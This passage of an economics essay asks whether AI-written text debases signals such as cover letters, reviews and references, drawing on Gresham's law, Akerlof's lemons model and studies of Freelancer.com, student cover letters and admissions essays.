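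Reputation still protects some signals of trust. A reference is worth more from a manager the employer knows, and a review is worth more from an account with years of purchases. AI can write either in seconds, but it cannot supply the manager's reputation or the account's purchase history.

### What polished prose used to test

When a job doesn't require fluent English, judging applicants by the fluency of their cover letters disadvantages able people who grew up speaking another language, had poor schooling or had nobody to correct their drafts. Applicants were getting help with their writing long before chatbots. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Benzell recalls that his high school helped him write a CV. Cowgill compares AI to tutoring for the SAT, the American college admission test, where a high score may partly reflect being able to afford classes.

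In the pitch model, Cowgill and colleagues assume that AI leaves the noise unchanged, but some of that noise may be differences in language and schooling that have no bearing on the job. Suppose these differences account for half of the noise and AI removes them. If AI had no other effect, ρ² would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Even if AI also added a boost unrelated to expertise, with a variance of 0.25, ρ² would be 0.57, so readers would still learn more than they did before AI.

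*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports the largest test of what happens when jobseekers get help with their writing. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people registered with an online labour market, more than 80 percent of them in countries where English is not the native language. The researchers randomly gave half of them a tool that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. The tool was not generative, so it could not answer prompts or write whole paragraphs.

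About 195,000 people completed a profile and received the platform's approval. In their first month, 3.3 percent of those with the tool found work and 3.1 percent of those without it did, a relative increase of 8 percent. The hired workers who had used the tool also earned 10 percent more per hour. Employers gave the two groups nearly the same private ratings, 8.56 out of 10 with the tool and 8.63 without it, a difference that chance could explain. If good writing had been a sign of ability, employers should have been disappointed by the workers whose writing the tool had improved.

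Wiles and colleagues' explanation, which they call the "clarity view", is that better writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. Suppose fifty of a hundred applicants are able, but only thirty of those fifty write clearly enough to show it. Employers can't tell the other twenty from the fifty weak applicants, who have little to show however well they write. If a writing tool helps ten more able applicants describe their experience clearly, employers can identify forty instead of thirty.

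The explanation assumes that weak applicants cannot produce a convincing profile, however hard they try. A tool that only corrects grammar leaves that assumption mostly intact. A generative tool can supply a weak applicant with plausible achievements and the right technical terms, so the result may not hold for ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues themselves expect writing tools to "ruin" writing as a signal of ability, if it ever was one.

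The ratings are also weaker evidence than they appear. Only about 7 percent of the hires in the group with the tool were extra hires, so the average would barely change even if those workers were much worse. Taken at face value, the two averages imply that the extra workers would have scored about 7.6, one point below the others, with a wide margin of error. Wiles and colleagues calculate a less than one-in-ten chance that the extra workers were 2.4 points worse. The experiment makes a large drop in quality unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

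The study gives only limited support to the hope that better tools will close the language gap. The tool corrected more errors for workers from outside the main English-speaking countries, but their chance of being hired rose by 8.4 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be random. Without the tool, workers from English-speaking countries were about twice as likely as the rest to find work in their first month, and most of that gap remained with it.

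### Evidence that would count against adjustment

If readers adjust, the weight they give a good signal should shrink about as fast as its power to predict quality. Discounting would have failed if employers kept valuing polished letters as much even though the letters predicted less. A general fall in trust would not show that discounting had worked, because readers must discount the right texts. Experiments on suspicion would count against this view if people distrusted honest writers while believing fluent fakes.

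The view also depends on readers finding and using better evidence. People who say they would pay $2 more for a background check may not buy one. If employers responded to uninformative letters by choosing almost at random, or by hiring fewer strangers, they would have adjusted to the loss without replacing the information the letters once provided.

The argument from fairness would fail if employers replaced the letter with something less fair. Cowgill and colleagues raise the possibility that screeners will fall back on demographic traits, as some employers did after American "ban the box" reforms stopped them from asking applicants about criminal records. Employers could also rely more on famous universities or personal connections. Able applicants from poorer families or non-English-speaking countries, whom the end of the polished letter was supposed to help, might then find it harder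 to get interviews.

The test for distribution is whether fakes succeed in proportion to their number even when nobody promotes them. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument implies that most unpromoted fakes would go unnoticed. If large numbers of unpromoted fake reviews reliably increased a product's sales, that would show that the effort of writing had been an important safeguard, at least on websites that display and count every review they receive.

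## Do bad signals drive out good ones? The lesson of monetary history

People usually quote Gresham's law as "bad money drives out good". If something similar holds for signals, AI-generated text could make honest letters and reviews disappear as well as dilute them, and readers could not recover the lost information by discounting those that remain. Economists disagree about when the law holds even for coins, but the conditions they debate help show which written signals are most at risk.

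### When cheap money drives out dear

The economist Henry Dunning Macleod named the law in 1858 after the merchant Thomas Gresham, who had told Elizabeth I that good and bad coin could not circulate together. Mundell (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, calls this claim a glaring error. Good and bad coins often circulated side by side, and Roman hoards contain coins struck more than three centuries apart. Over the long run, strong currencies have tended to displace weak ones. The florins and ducats of the Italian city-states became international money because they were among the best coins anyone had made.

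Mundell's corrected version of Gresham's law is "cheap money drives out dear, if they exchange for the same price". It applies only when the two kinds of money are worth the same for some purposes and different amounts for others. A worn shilling and a new one buy the same loaf, but a goldsmith or a foreign merchant will give more for the new one. Someone who has both therefore spends the worn shilling and melts or exports the new one.

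Even then, good coins leave only when people have more money than they need. Mundell cites the philosopher David Hume's example of an imaginary kingdom that could hold £30 million of money, with £12 million in paper and £18 million in coin. If the government issued another £8 million of paper, £8 million of coin would go abroad and £10 million would stay. The total would still be £30 million, so prices would not rise until nearly all the coin had gone. In practice the trouble starts earlier, because people who see what is happening begin to hoard the remaining coin.

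### Why anyone accepts a bad coin at face value

A seller who can recognise a bad coin has no obvious reason to treat it like a good one. In *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* (1983; journal version 1986), Rolnick and Weber argue that sellers often don't treat the two alike. If a good coin is worth more than its face value, the buyer and seller can agree on a premium, and the coin stays in use. Good money disappears from circulation only where using it at a premium costs too much.

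That cost depends on the coin's denomination. When there were 240 pence to the pound, a 5 percent premium on a one-pound coin was 12 pence, which was easy to pay. On a penny it was a twentieth of a penny, and no coin was worth that little. Rolnick and Weber therefore expect undervalued small change to disappear and undervalued large coins to circulate at a premium. They also doubt that two moneys can exchange at an official rate that differs from the market rate, because traders could then make unlimited profits at the mint's expense.

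Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, replies that Gresham's law needs only legal tender rules that punish people for discriminating between good and bad money, not any such exchange at the mint. Tudor England had such rules. During the debasements, Parliament forbade anyone to give or take a coin above its official value, and offenders faced fines, prison and the loss of the money.

These penalties put buyers and sellers in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. For example, a customer might have two shillings, a good one with silver worth 10 and a bad one with silver worth 5. The shopkeeper must decide how much cloth a shilling buys before she knows which one she will get. A full length of cloth is worth 12 to the customer and costs her 8, while a half length is worth 6 and costs her 4. Their gains are:

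| | Shopkeeper sells a full length | Shopkeeper sells a half length |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays with the good shilling | Customer 2, shopkeeper 2 | Customer −4, shopkeeper 6 |
| Customer pays with the bad shilling | Customer 7, shopkeeper −3 | Customer 1, shopkeeper 1 |

Whatever the shopkeeper does, the customer gains 5 more by paying with the bad shilling. Whichever shilling he uses, she gains 4 more by selling the half length. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 2 each if he had paid with the good shilling and she had sold the full length. If the law let her sell a full length for a good shilling and a half length for a bad one, the customer would do better to spend the good shilling.

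Selgin's encyclopedia article *Gresham's Law* gives an example of this freedom. After the California gold rush, private mints issued gold coins that nobody had to accept. The mints that made good coins thrived, and less reputable ones failed. Rolnick and Weber also draw evidence from California, where people later used gold and took greenbacks, the federal government's paper money, at a discount. Selgin answers that Gresham's law doesn't apply to that case because the local authorities refused to enforce the federal legal tender law. He adds that the nuisance of paying a premium can work against good or bad money, so it cannot explain why bad money so often drove out good.

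Both explanations may be right for different written signals. No law fines an employer for ignoring a cover letter, but a shopper buying a kettle may accept its five-star rating because questioning it takes too much effort for such a small purchase. Some institutions have rules that require them to count or consider every signal they receive, and these rules have an effect similar to that of the legal tender laws Selgin describes.

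### What happened to England's good coins

England's experience after the Great Debasement shows how much the effect of bad coins on good ones depends on the terms of exchange. The mint began issuing fine silver coins again in late 1551, but the base ones stayed in use until 1560. Most of the fine coins were apparently still circulating in January 1559, though many historians had assumed that they vanished at once. Li compared the mint's estimated output with a mint official's estimate of the coins in circulation at that date. If all the missing coins were silver, about 14 percent of the fine silver had left circulation. The loss was at most 36.5 percent for Edward VI's fine silver coins and about 4 percent for those of his successor, Mary. These figures are rough because few of the mint's accounts for the period survive.

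So many fine coins stayed partly because the government had halved the face value of the base coins in August 1551. The base coins did much less harm once people stopped accepting them at their old value. The better ones now contained about 90 percent as much silver for their face value as the new fine coins, so people gained little by hoarding the fine ones. Mary's coins also looked so different from the base ones that ordinary people could probably tell them apart.

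Merchants discriminated between coins even during the debasement. Li finds that the exchange rate between London and Antwerp followed the silver content of the less debased coins that merchants preferred to use, not that of the newest issues. The rate lagged by about three years at first and later by about eighteen months. Although merchants handled money for a living, Li thinks they probably needed that time to realise that they could profit by exchanging old coins for debased ones.

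Li's account of the divide between merchants and the public draws on the model in Velde, Weber and Wright's *A Model of Commodity Money, with Applications to Gresham's Law* (1999). When people cannot always judge a coin's quality, the model allows several stable outcomes. Light coins, heavy coins, both or neither may circulate, and where both do, people may value them by weight or at face value. The outcome in each country depends on the circumstances, so the model does not imply that bad coins drive out good ones as a general rule.

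In April 1551 the English mint paid £6.00 in new coin for a pound weight of pure silver, from which it made £14.40 in coin. The owner got back only 42 percent of the silver. This was still a good bargain if shopkeepers took the coins at face value, because the same amount of silver had earned its owner only £2.38 in 1526. If shopkeepers had weighed the coins, the owner would have lost more than half of the silver's value.

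Yet Rolnick, Weber and Velde (1996), in *The Debasement Puzzle*, found that medieval debasements brought unusually large amounts of metal to the mints even though people valued coins by weight at least some of the time. They rejected face-value circulation, debts fixed in money and slow-moving prices as explanations. Similarly, a large volume of AI-written letters would not prove that employers still accept such letters at face value.

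### The market for lemons

Good and bad things can sell at the same price even without legal tender laws. This happens in the used-car market mentioned earlier because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons" in American slang). *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can destroy the market.

Akerlof's model works as follows, with his units changed to pounds. Cars are worth anything from nothing to £2,000 to their present owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth half as much again to a buyer. If every car were for sale, the average one would be worth £1,000 to its owner and £1,500 to a buyer, so buyers would pay no more than £1,500. But at that price, the owners of the best cars keep them:

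| Price | Cars that owners will sell | Average value to owners | Most that buyers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | All | £1,000 | £1,500 |
| £1,500 | Those worth up to £1,500 | £750 | £1,125 |
| £1,125 | Those worth up to £1,125 | £563 | £844 |
| £844 | Those worth up to £844 | £422 | £633 |

Each round cuts the price by a quarter and removes the best remaining cars, until nobody trades. Every car would have been worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so the lost trades do harm well beyond the money that cheated buyers lose. More generally, Akerlof argues that dishonest dealing drives honest dealing out of the market.

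Akerlof calls the analogy with Gresham's law "instructive, but not complete". Only the seller of a car knows whether it is good, but he presumes that both buyer and seller can tell good money from bad. This fits Tudor merchants better than Tudor villagers, many of whom could not tell one base coin from another. Most people offered a bad coin in 1551 were therefore in a similar position to Akerlof's car buyer.

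Bad signals can be valued the same as good ones because people can't tell them apart or because a rule treats them alike, and the two problems need different remedies. A better test helps an employer who can't tell which letters are honest. It does much less for a shopper who already suspects that a review is fake, if the site still counts that review in the average rating.

Signals may also break down less completely than Akerlof's used-car market. In the letter example, applicants keep writing even after employers mark letters down, because a letter is still worth the effort. But an honest reviewer gains nothing from a review except perhaps the satisfaction of helping someone, so a modest loss of trust might be enough to make him give up. Honest reviews could therefore disappear sooner than honest applications.

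### Which signals pass at par

The table applies these ideas to the four kinds of signal. The "metal" is whatever gives a signal its value, as silver did for a coin.

| Signal | Who issues it | The "metal" | What forces acceptance at par | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and credentials | Applicants write letters, former managers write references and universities award degrees | Ability and serious interest in the job | Almost nothing for letters; for degrees, rules that treat all degrees of the same level alike | Low for confirming a degree; high for testing ability |
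| Online reviews | Customers, through the site that publishes them | A real purchase and an honest opinion | Average star ratings, which count every accepted review | High for a shopper; lower for a site with sales records |
| Citations | Authors of scholarly and legal texts | A real source that the author consulted and that supports the claim | Raw citation counts, which add one for each citation | Low for confirming that a source exists; high for confirming that it supports the claim |
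| Written testimony | Witnesses and members of the public | A real person who saw or believes something and will answer for it | Duties to consider every comment sent to a public consultation | High, because somebody must find and question the person |

Some of these rules are stronger than others. An average gives a fake five-star review the same weight as an honest one. Officials with a duty to consider every comment must read a fake letter, but they don't have to believe it. Courts have more freedom still, since a judge can hear two sworn statements and reject one.

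Mundell, Selgin and Akerlof were writing about coins and cars, so what follows for AI-generated text is an inference from their conditions and not a finding of theirs. It starts with the question of when a reader will bother to check. If a share *q* of signals is bad, accepting a bad one costs the reader *L*, and a reliable check costs *c*, then checking is worthwhile only if

*q* × *L* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *L*

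When the stakes are low, bad signals can become more common before checking is worthwhile. Suppose a shopper might waste £30 on a kettle and values the ten minutes it takes to check the reviews at £3. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 percent of reviews are bad. An employer who might lose £10,000 on a poor hire, and can run a £100 trial, should do so once more than 1 percent of applications are bad. The same reasoning explains what happened to small change in Rolnick and Weber's account, since paying a premium was a lot of trouble relative to the coin's value.

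Low-stakes signals accepted at par should suffer most. Star ratings and raw citation counts are the clearest examples, because few readers have much reason to check any single review or citation and the totals include them all. Sworn statements in contested cases should hold up best, since the other side has a strong motive and an opportunity to challenge them. Cover letters fall in between, because they may quickly stop being informative, but employers are free to give them less weight.

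Each shopper may have little at stake in a review, but the combined stakes can be large for a site, which could check the review once for thousands of shoppers. A site that did this thoroughly would be an exception to the prediction. The reasoning behind the prediction would be wrong if unchecked ratings still predicted product quality while sworn statements in contested cases became unreliable.

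### Where the comparison fails

Someone who receives a signal usually can't pass it on like a coin. A shopkeeper who took a bad shilling could pass it on, so she cared mainly about whether others would accept it. An employer who accepts a misleading letter must live with the hire, so he has more reason to look closely. Citations are a partial exception, because an author can copy one from somebody else's reference list without opening the source. A sender also keeps a signal after using it, so the same letter can go to a hundred employers.

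Unlike coins, signals also have no melt value. A good coin that left circulation still existed as bullion, in a hoard or in another country, and could return when conditions improved. Selgin notes that lowering the official value of bad coins can bring good ones back into use. A careful review that was never written cannot be brought back this way, so if honest customers lose the habit of reviewing, a site must persuade them to start again.

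In Mundell's account, bad coins displace good ones because a country needs only so much money. Nothing limits the number of reviews in the same way, so a fake review can appear beside an honest one without removing it. A reader's limited time is the nearest equivalent to a fixed demand for money. An employer who stops after fifty letters may miss an able applicant whose letter is fifty-first, even if the first fifty are all worthless.

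The most important difference from coinage is that AI-generated text can still be true. Adding copper to a silver coin of a given weight always reduces the silver in it. But a witness who uses a chatbot to describe an accident still gives the court what it needs if the account is accurate and she checks it and takes responsibility for it. A witness can also lie in a statement she writes by hand, so the share of text written by AI is a poor measure of debasement. A letter of remorse may lose most of its value if AI wrote it, but an AI-generated reference list loses none if the author has read the sources and they support the text.

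### How recoinage ended debasement, and who paid

Governments ended debasements by recoinage, withdrawing the bad coins and issuing good ones. Leaving people to check the coins they received had not worked. A University of Cambridge article on research by the historian Jennifer Bishop describes a 1556 instruction not to accept any coin without weighing it, although most people did not own the equipment.

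By then the government had also lost much of its credibility. In 1551 a rumour spread that the Earl of Warwick was running a secret mint, because people thought they saw his badge, a bear and ragged staff, on the new shillings. *Currency, conversation, and control* recounts the Privy Council's explanation that the lions on the coins were so badly formed that they looked like staffs. The Holy Roman Emperor's ambassador found this explanation even more suspicious than the rumour. Elizabeth's officers stamped the base coins in public in 1560, partly because of earlier rumours about dishonest mint officials.

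Base shillings, originally valued at 12 pence, had fallen to 6 pence when Elizabeth's government cut the better sort to 4½ pence and the worst to 2¼ pence. Li's figures for silver content imply that, before wear, the better shilling held enough silver to make about 5.4 pence of new coin and the worst enough for about 2.7 pence. The Crown could therefore buy the old coins for less than their silver was worth. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Restoring England's currency*, the Crown replaced the base money within a year and made an estimated profit of £50,000.

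Whoever held the coins bore the loss. The halving of 1551 had already cut the face value of the base coins in circulation by about £1.2 million, almost as much as the Crown had gained from the entire debasement. Many holders had presumably accepted the coins in good faith or because the law gave them no choice.

The recoinage of 1696 dealt with clipped coins, so it is the closer parallel to AI-generated text. Mundell reports that the authorities hanged seven men and burned a woman in a single morning for clipping, but clipping continued. Kleer (2001) notes in *Reappraising Locke's case against "raising the coin"* that the silver coins the Exchequer received in taxes were on average 16 percent underweight at the start of the war with France in 1689 and 50 percent underweight by mid-1695.

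William Lowndes, the Secretary of the Treasury, proposed raising the face value of silver coins, which would have meant accepting a lower standard. The philosopher John Locke opposed him, and the government restored the old standard. It promised to take clipped coins at face value until a deadline. Birnie explains in *Money, Banking, Public Finance* that the government managed this exchange so badly that only the rich benefited. The recoinage cost the state £2.7 million, which it recovered through a tax on windows. Poor people who could not get rid of their clipped coins lost at least another £1 million, more than a quarter of the total cost.

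Much of the new silver soon went abroad. Mundell blames the Bank of England's new notes, which replaced coin at home, and an official gold price that made silver worth more in Holland. Minting good coins was not enough to keep them in circulation, because people could still pay with something cheaper.

Most written signals cannot be recalled the way a mint recalls coins, but a shopping site could try something similar with its reviews by deleting any it cannot link to a purchase. Sellers who had bought fake reviews would lose them. Honest sellers would also lose genuine reviews from customers who had bought the product elsewhere, and a small firm with only a few reviews might have none left.

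## Do job applications, references and degrees still reveal ability?

Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for small online jobs, is an unusually good place to test whether employers stop relying on written applications once AI makes them uninformative. The site records what each applicant wrote, whom the employer hired and how the job turned out.

### Proposals before and after ChatGPT

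Applicants on Freelancer.com send a short written proposal and a bid, the price they ask for the whole job. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250.

To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, they had a language model score it from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description and understood the goal. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal almost identical to another by the same applicant scored zero for tailoring. The total could range from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

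Galdin and Silbert measured a freelancer's effort by the time from when she first clicked on the job description to when she sent her proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, and freelancers who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals. The same was true across proposals by one person. Freelancers who spent more time were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

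The table compares the market before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The later figures cover only jobs posted after late March 2024, except for the number of applications. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. The reputation score is the site's summary of a freelancer's past work and reviews. The last two rows are rough calculations from Galdin and Silbert's results for freelancers whose bids and other visible characteristics were similar.

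| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of proposal scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Cut in the bid that helped an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result with a proposal one standard deviation better | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
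| Extra chance of a five-star result with a reputation one standard deviation better | 8 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Afterwards, the difference in results associated with a better proposal fell from 5 points to 1. The remaining 1 point could easily be due to chance, so a better proposal no longer reliably predicted a better result. The later figure comes from only 1,659 hires, but chance would not readily explain the drop. Both figures leave out rejected applicants, who have no results to compare. An employer who hires someone despite a generic proposal probably has another good reason, so both figures may understate how much proposals reveal.

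The proposals varied more in quality than before, whereas the letters in the earlier example all became equally good. But the differences between proposals no longer reflected how much effort applicants had made. When applicants used the site's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer on a proposal got lower scores. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge it from the text.

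This is strong evidence that AI made proposals less informative. The evidence that employers kept taking them at face value is weaker. The amount that employers would in effect pay for a better proposal fell by 42 percent, while its power to predict a five-star result fell by about 75 percent. Employers therefore seem to have discounted proposals too little, although the later estimate is imprecise and the discount may have been about right. Employers may also like tailored proposals for reasons that ratings don't capture, such as having less to explain.

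Employers reacted quickly, and faster than merchants did during the Great Debasement. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher had a 30 to 40 percent better chance of success. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 percent once the site had introduced its own writing tool in April 2023.

### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. They used data collected before ChatGPT, so the simulation doesn't show whom employers hired afterwards.

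Galdin and Silbert first estimated how an applicant's bid and effort affected her chance of getting a job. If applicants weigh that chance against their costs, their bids and effort roughly reveal how able they are and the lowest pay they could accept. Galdin and Silbert then modeled a market without proposals, in which applicants chose new bids and employers judged them by price and visible characteristics such as country and reputation.

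In the simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The average winning bid fell by 5 percent, from $108 to $103. Total surplus, the combined gain of workers and employers, fell by only 1 percent.

Total surplus fell so little partly because employers paid less for the less able people they hired, and ended up very slightly better off. Freelancers as a group lost 4 percent, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Able freelancers who could not afford to work for low pay lost the most, and employers hired the most expensive of them 24 percent less often. The simulation supports the fear that honest and able senders lose when a signal fails, but little in it suggests that the whole market suffers badly, let alone collapses like Akerlof's used-car market.

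The simulation depends heavily on the assumption that able people find it easier to write a good proposal, because its estimates of ability are based on it. It also doesn't include any new ways for employers to test applicants. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first 10 percent of a job and see how it goes, which would recover some of the lost information.

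The real market has held up reasonably well so far. After ChatGPT's release, employers filled jobs 97 percent as often as before, and freelancers completed them 99 percent as often. Winning bids fell by about 5 percent, as in the simulation, but all bids fell by nearly as much, so employers did not clearly develop a stronger preference for cheap applicants. These averages don't show whether the most able freelancers lost work to others.

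### Where employers looked instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines how employers on the same site reacted to its AI writing tool. Members who paid at least $8.95 a month could generate a cover letter with one click, and employers could not see who had done so. The study covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Its measure of tailoring is simpler than Galdin and Silbert's, based on how many distinctive words a letter shares with the job description.

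Applicants sent more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of requesting them. Those who had previously written the most generic letters improved the most. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (on this site, invitations to a private chat) weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

Employers gave less weight to tailoring even in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36 percent for those letters, compared with 70 percent for letters written with the tool. Some applicants who didn't use the tool probably used ChatGPT instead. But anyone who still tailored letters by hand got less credit for the same work, which is the harm to honest senders that the debasement view predicts.

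Experienced employers cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and inexperienced ones by just over a quarter. Few employers on the site hire repeatedly, so most probably didn't learn from a series of disappointing hires. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have heard about AI or noticed the unusual number of polished letters. People can apparently discount a signal before they have much firsthand evidence that it has failed.

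Employers also relied more on reputation scores when deciding which freelancers to call back. The link between scores and callbacks became 22 percent stronger, although reputation did not become more important in the final choice. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This is some of the best evidence that readers adjust, though it covers only the first five months after the launch.

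Galdin and Silbert's model casts some doubt on whether reputation can replace what proposals once revealed about ability. They estimate that an applicant's visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Yet in their records of finished jobs, reputation predicted five-star results at least as well as proposals ever did. This may be because the model infers ability from the effort someone puts into a particular application, so its estimate may partly measure how well she suits that job or how much she wants it. If so, employers who rely on work histories would still learn who usually does good work, but less about who is right for the job.

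This adjustment is hardest on newcomers, who have no history to show. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 84 percent of applicants after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site, up from 71 percent before. Newcomers could once make up for a missing record with two minutes of careful writing, but that is now much less likely to work.

### Better letters but no more interviews

Students applying for their first full-time job are in a similar position, because they have little work experience. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied such applicants in *Labor market signals* (2026), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded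 each letter without knowing that some students had used ChatGPT.

ChatGPT raised the average grade of students' application letters by 0.22 standard deviations. The gain was largest at the bottom of the range, at 0.32, so the letters became more alike in quality. According to the debasement view, this is how AI should weaken a signal. But recruiters were not noticeably more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT.

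The reason seems to be that ChatGPT improved parts of the letter that recruiters already gave little weight. Their interest in an applicant depended most on the motivation section and the letter's clarity. Students often asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation, but it mainly improved their openings and closings. Although it also cut grammatical errors by more than a third, its longer words made the text harder to read. With only 137 students, however, the experiment could have missed a modest change in interview chances, and the students used the free version of ChatGPT, which was far weaker than current models.

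In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters read letters from the first. Some tried to identify the letters that ChatGPT had helped with and were right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Others were told which letters those were, which made them more willing to interview students who had written without help but no less willing to interview those who had used ChatGPT. The increase was largest for the best unaided letters, but the experiment used only twelve letters, and only two of those were unaided letters from the top third.

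These recruiters wanted to reward independent work but could not recognise it. In ordinary hiring, a student who writes an excellent letter on her own would therefore miss out on a bonus that employers would want to give her. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted letters could reduce the efficiency of matching graduates with employers by up to 0.8 percent. Like Galdin and Silbert's 1 percent, this figure comes from a model and is small for the market as a whole.

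### Admissions essays under a ban

Admissions officers at an American university recognised AI better than the Dutch study's recruiters did, and they seem to have penalised it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to a master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme required five essays and, from 2023, a signed statement that the applicant had not used generative AI. In 2025, a commercial detector still flagged 56 percent of applicants for sending at least one essay written mainly by AI. It had flagged almost none before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of that figure.

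The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity. But in 2023 and 2024, applicants who used AI were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who didn't. After adjusting for hundreds of characteristics, Isley and colleagues put the difference at about 3.5 percentage points for a typical user, who sent two or three AI-written essays. Among applicants with equally good essays, the difference was about 6 points, so better writing apparently offset part of the disadvantage of using AI. Unobserved differences between the applicants may explain some of the gap.

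The office did not use detection software, so any penalty had to come from the officers' own suspicions. In a test, officers rated how likely essays were to be AI-written. In a random pair of one AI-written and one human-written essay, the AI-written essay would get the higher rating about 70 percent of the time. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. An honest applicant whose style looked suspicious could therefore lose marks.

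The officers clearly did not trust every polished essay, which supports the view that readers adjust. It's less clear that adjusting helped them find able students. AI use had little connection with applicants' test scores, so penalising it may select people who follow the rules rather than those who will do well on the course. Penalising AI use also falls more heavily on international applicants, 69 percent of whom used AI in 2025, compared with 39 percent of domestic ones.

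A better test would be whether essays still predict how well students do after admission. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) links essays from three American institutions to students' later academic results, but deliberately includes only applicants from 2022 or earlier. Such data can provide a baseline, but the comparison also requires students who applied with AI available and have since received grades that do not themselves depend on AI.

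How much readers rely on essays also depends on what other evidence they have. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* (Menon, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes how American hospitals gave more weight to future doctors' written statements after a national medical exam became pass/fail, and so less useful for comparing applicants. Shortly afterwards, AI made such statements easy to produce. The harm may be limited, because the people who run the hospitals' training programmes still rank the statements among the least important factors, according to *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Generated and Human-Written Personal Statements* (Steele, Steratore and colleagues, 2025).

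### References and the referee's reputation

A reference might survive AI better than an essay because somebody other than the applicant vouches for it. The Wharton economist Judd Kessler declared the cover letter obsolete in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, but he makes this argument for references in a later column there. He points out that references were never hard to write, and that many referees use a template or ask the applicant for a first draft. Whether or not AI writes the letter, a referee risks her reputation, because the employer will ignore her next recommendation if she recommends someone unsuitable.

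An experiment by Kessler and Sara Heller supports the idea that the wording matters less than the endorsement. They randomly chose some participants in a New York summer jobs programme to be eligible for a letter of recommendation. Supervisors only filled in a short survey about each young person, and the researchers turned the positive answers into letters. They estimate that receiving a letter raised a young person's earnings by 4.9 percent over the next four years, so the letters evidently gave employers useful information.

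Kessler's argument is weaker where every applicant must provide references, because readers then learn little from the fact that an applicant has one. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, for example, requires three from everybody. Readers must instead compare how warmly and specifically the referees write, and AI can blur those differences.

Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, a small pilot study at West Virginia University. Eight doctors were asked to rate letters for seven candidates from 1 to 5, judging the letter rather than the candidate. They did not know that ChatGPT had written some of the letters.

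| | Stronger candidates | Weaker candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Letters by human referees | 3.63 | 2.85 |
| Letters by ChatGPT | 4.13 | 4.17 |

Only the human letters distinguished between stronger and weaker candidates. The pilot had so few candidates that this result is only suggestive. The researchers gave ChatGPT qualifications from the candidates' own personal statements, which is roughly what happens when a busy referee lets the applicant supply the material. A referee who gave ChatGPT her honest opinion might get a letter that still reflected it. The pilot supports the view that AI debases the wording of references, but the New York experiment suggests that a referee's willingness to recommend someone keeps its value.

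### Inflated grades, assisted work and forged diplomas

A degree is issued by a university, so it can lose value in ways that a cover letter cannot. The university can lower its standards, a student can pass by submitting AI-generated work, or somebody can forge a diploma. Only lowering standards is debasement in the strict sense. Asking the university to confirm a degree exposes forgery but not the other two problems.

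| | Who causes it | Closest comparison with coins | What the university can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade inflation | The university, by giving high grades for work that once earned lower ones | A ruler who puts less silver in each coin | The grade, but not what it would have been under the old standard |
| AI-assisted work | The student, by submitting work that AI did | A mint that stamps metal without testing it | The grade, but not whose skill earned it |
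| Forgery | The forger, by inventing or altering a document | A counterfeiter | Whether it awarded the degree at all |

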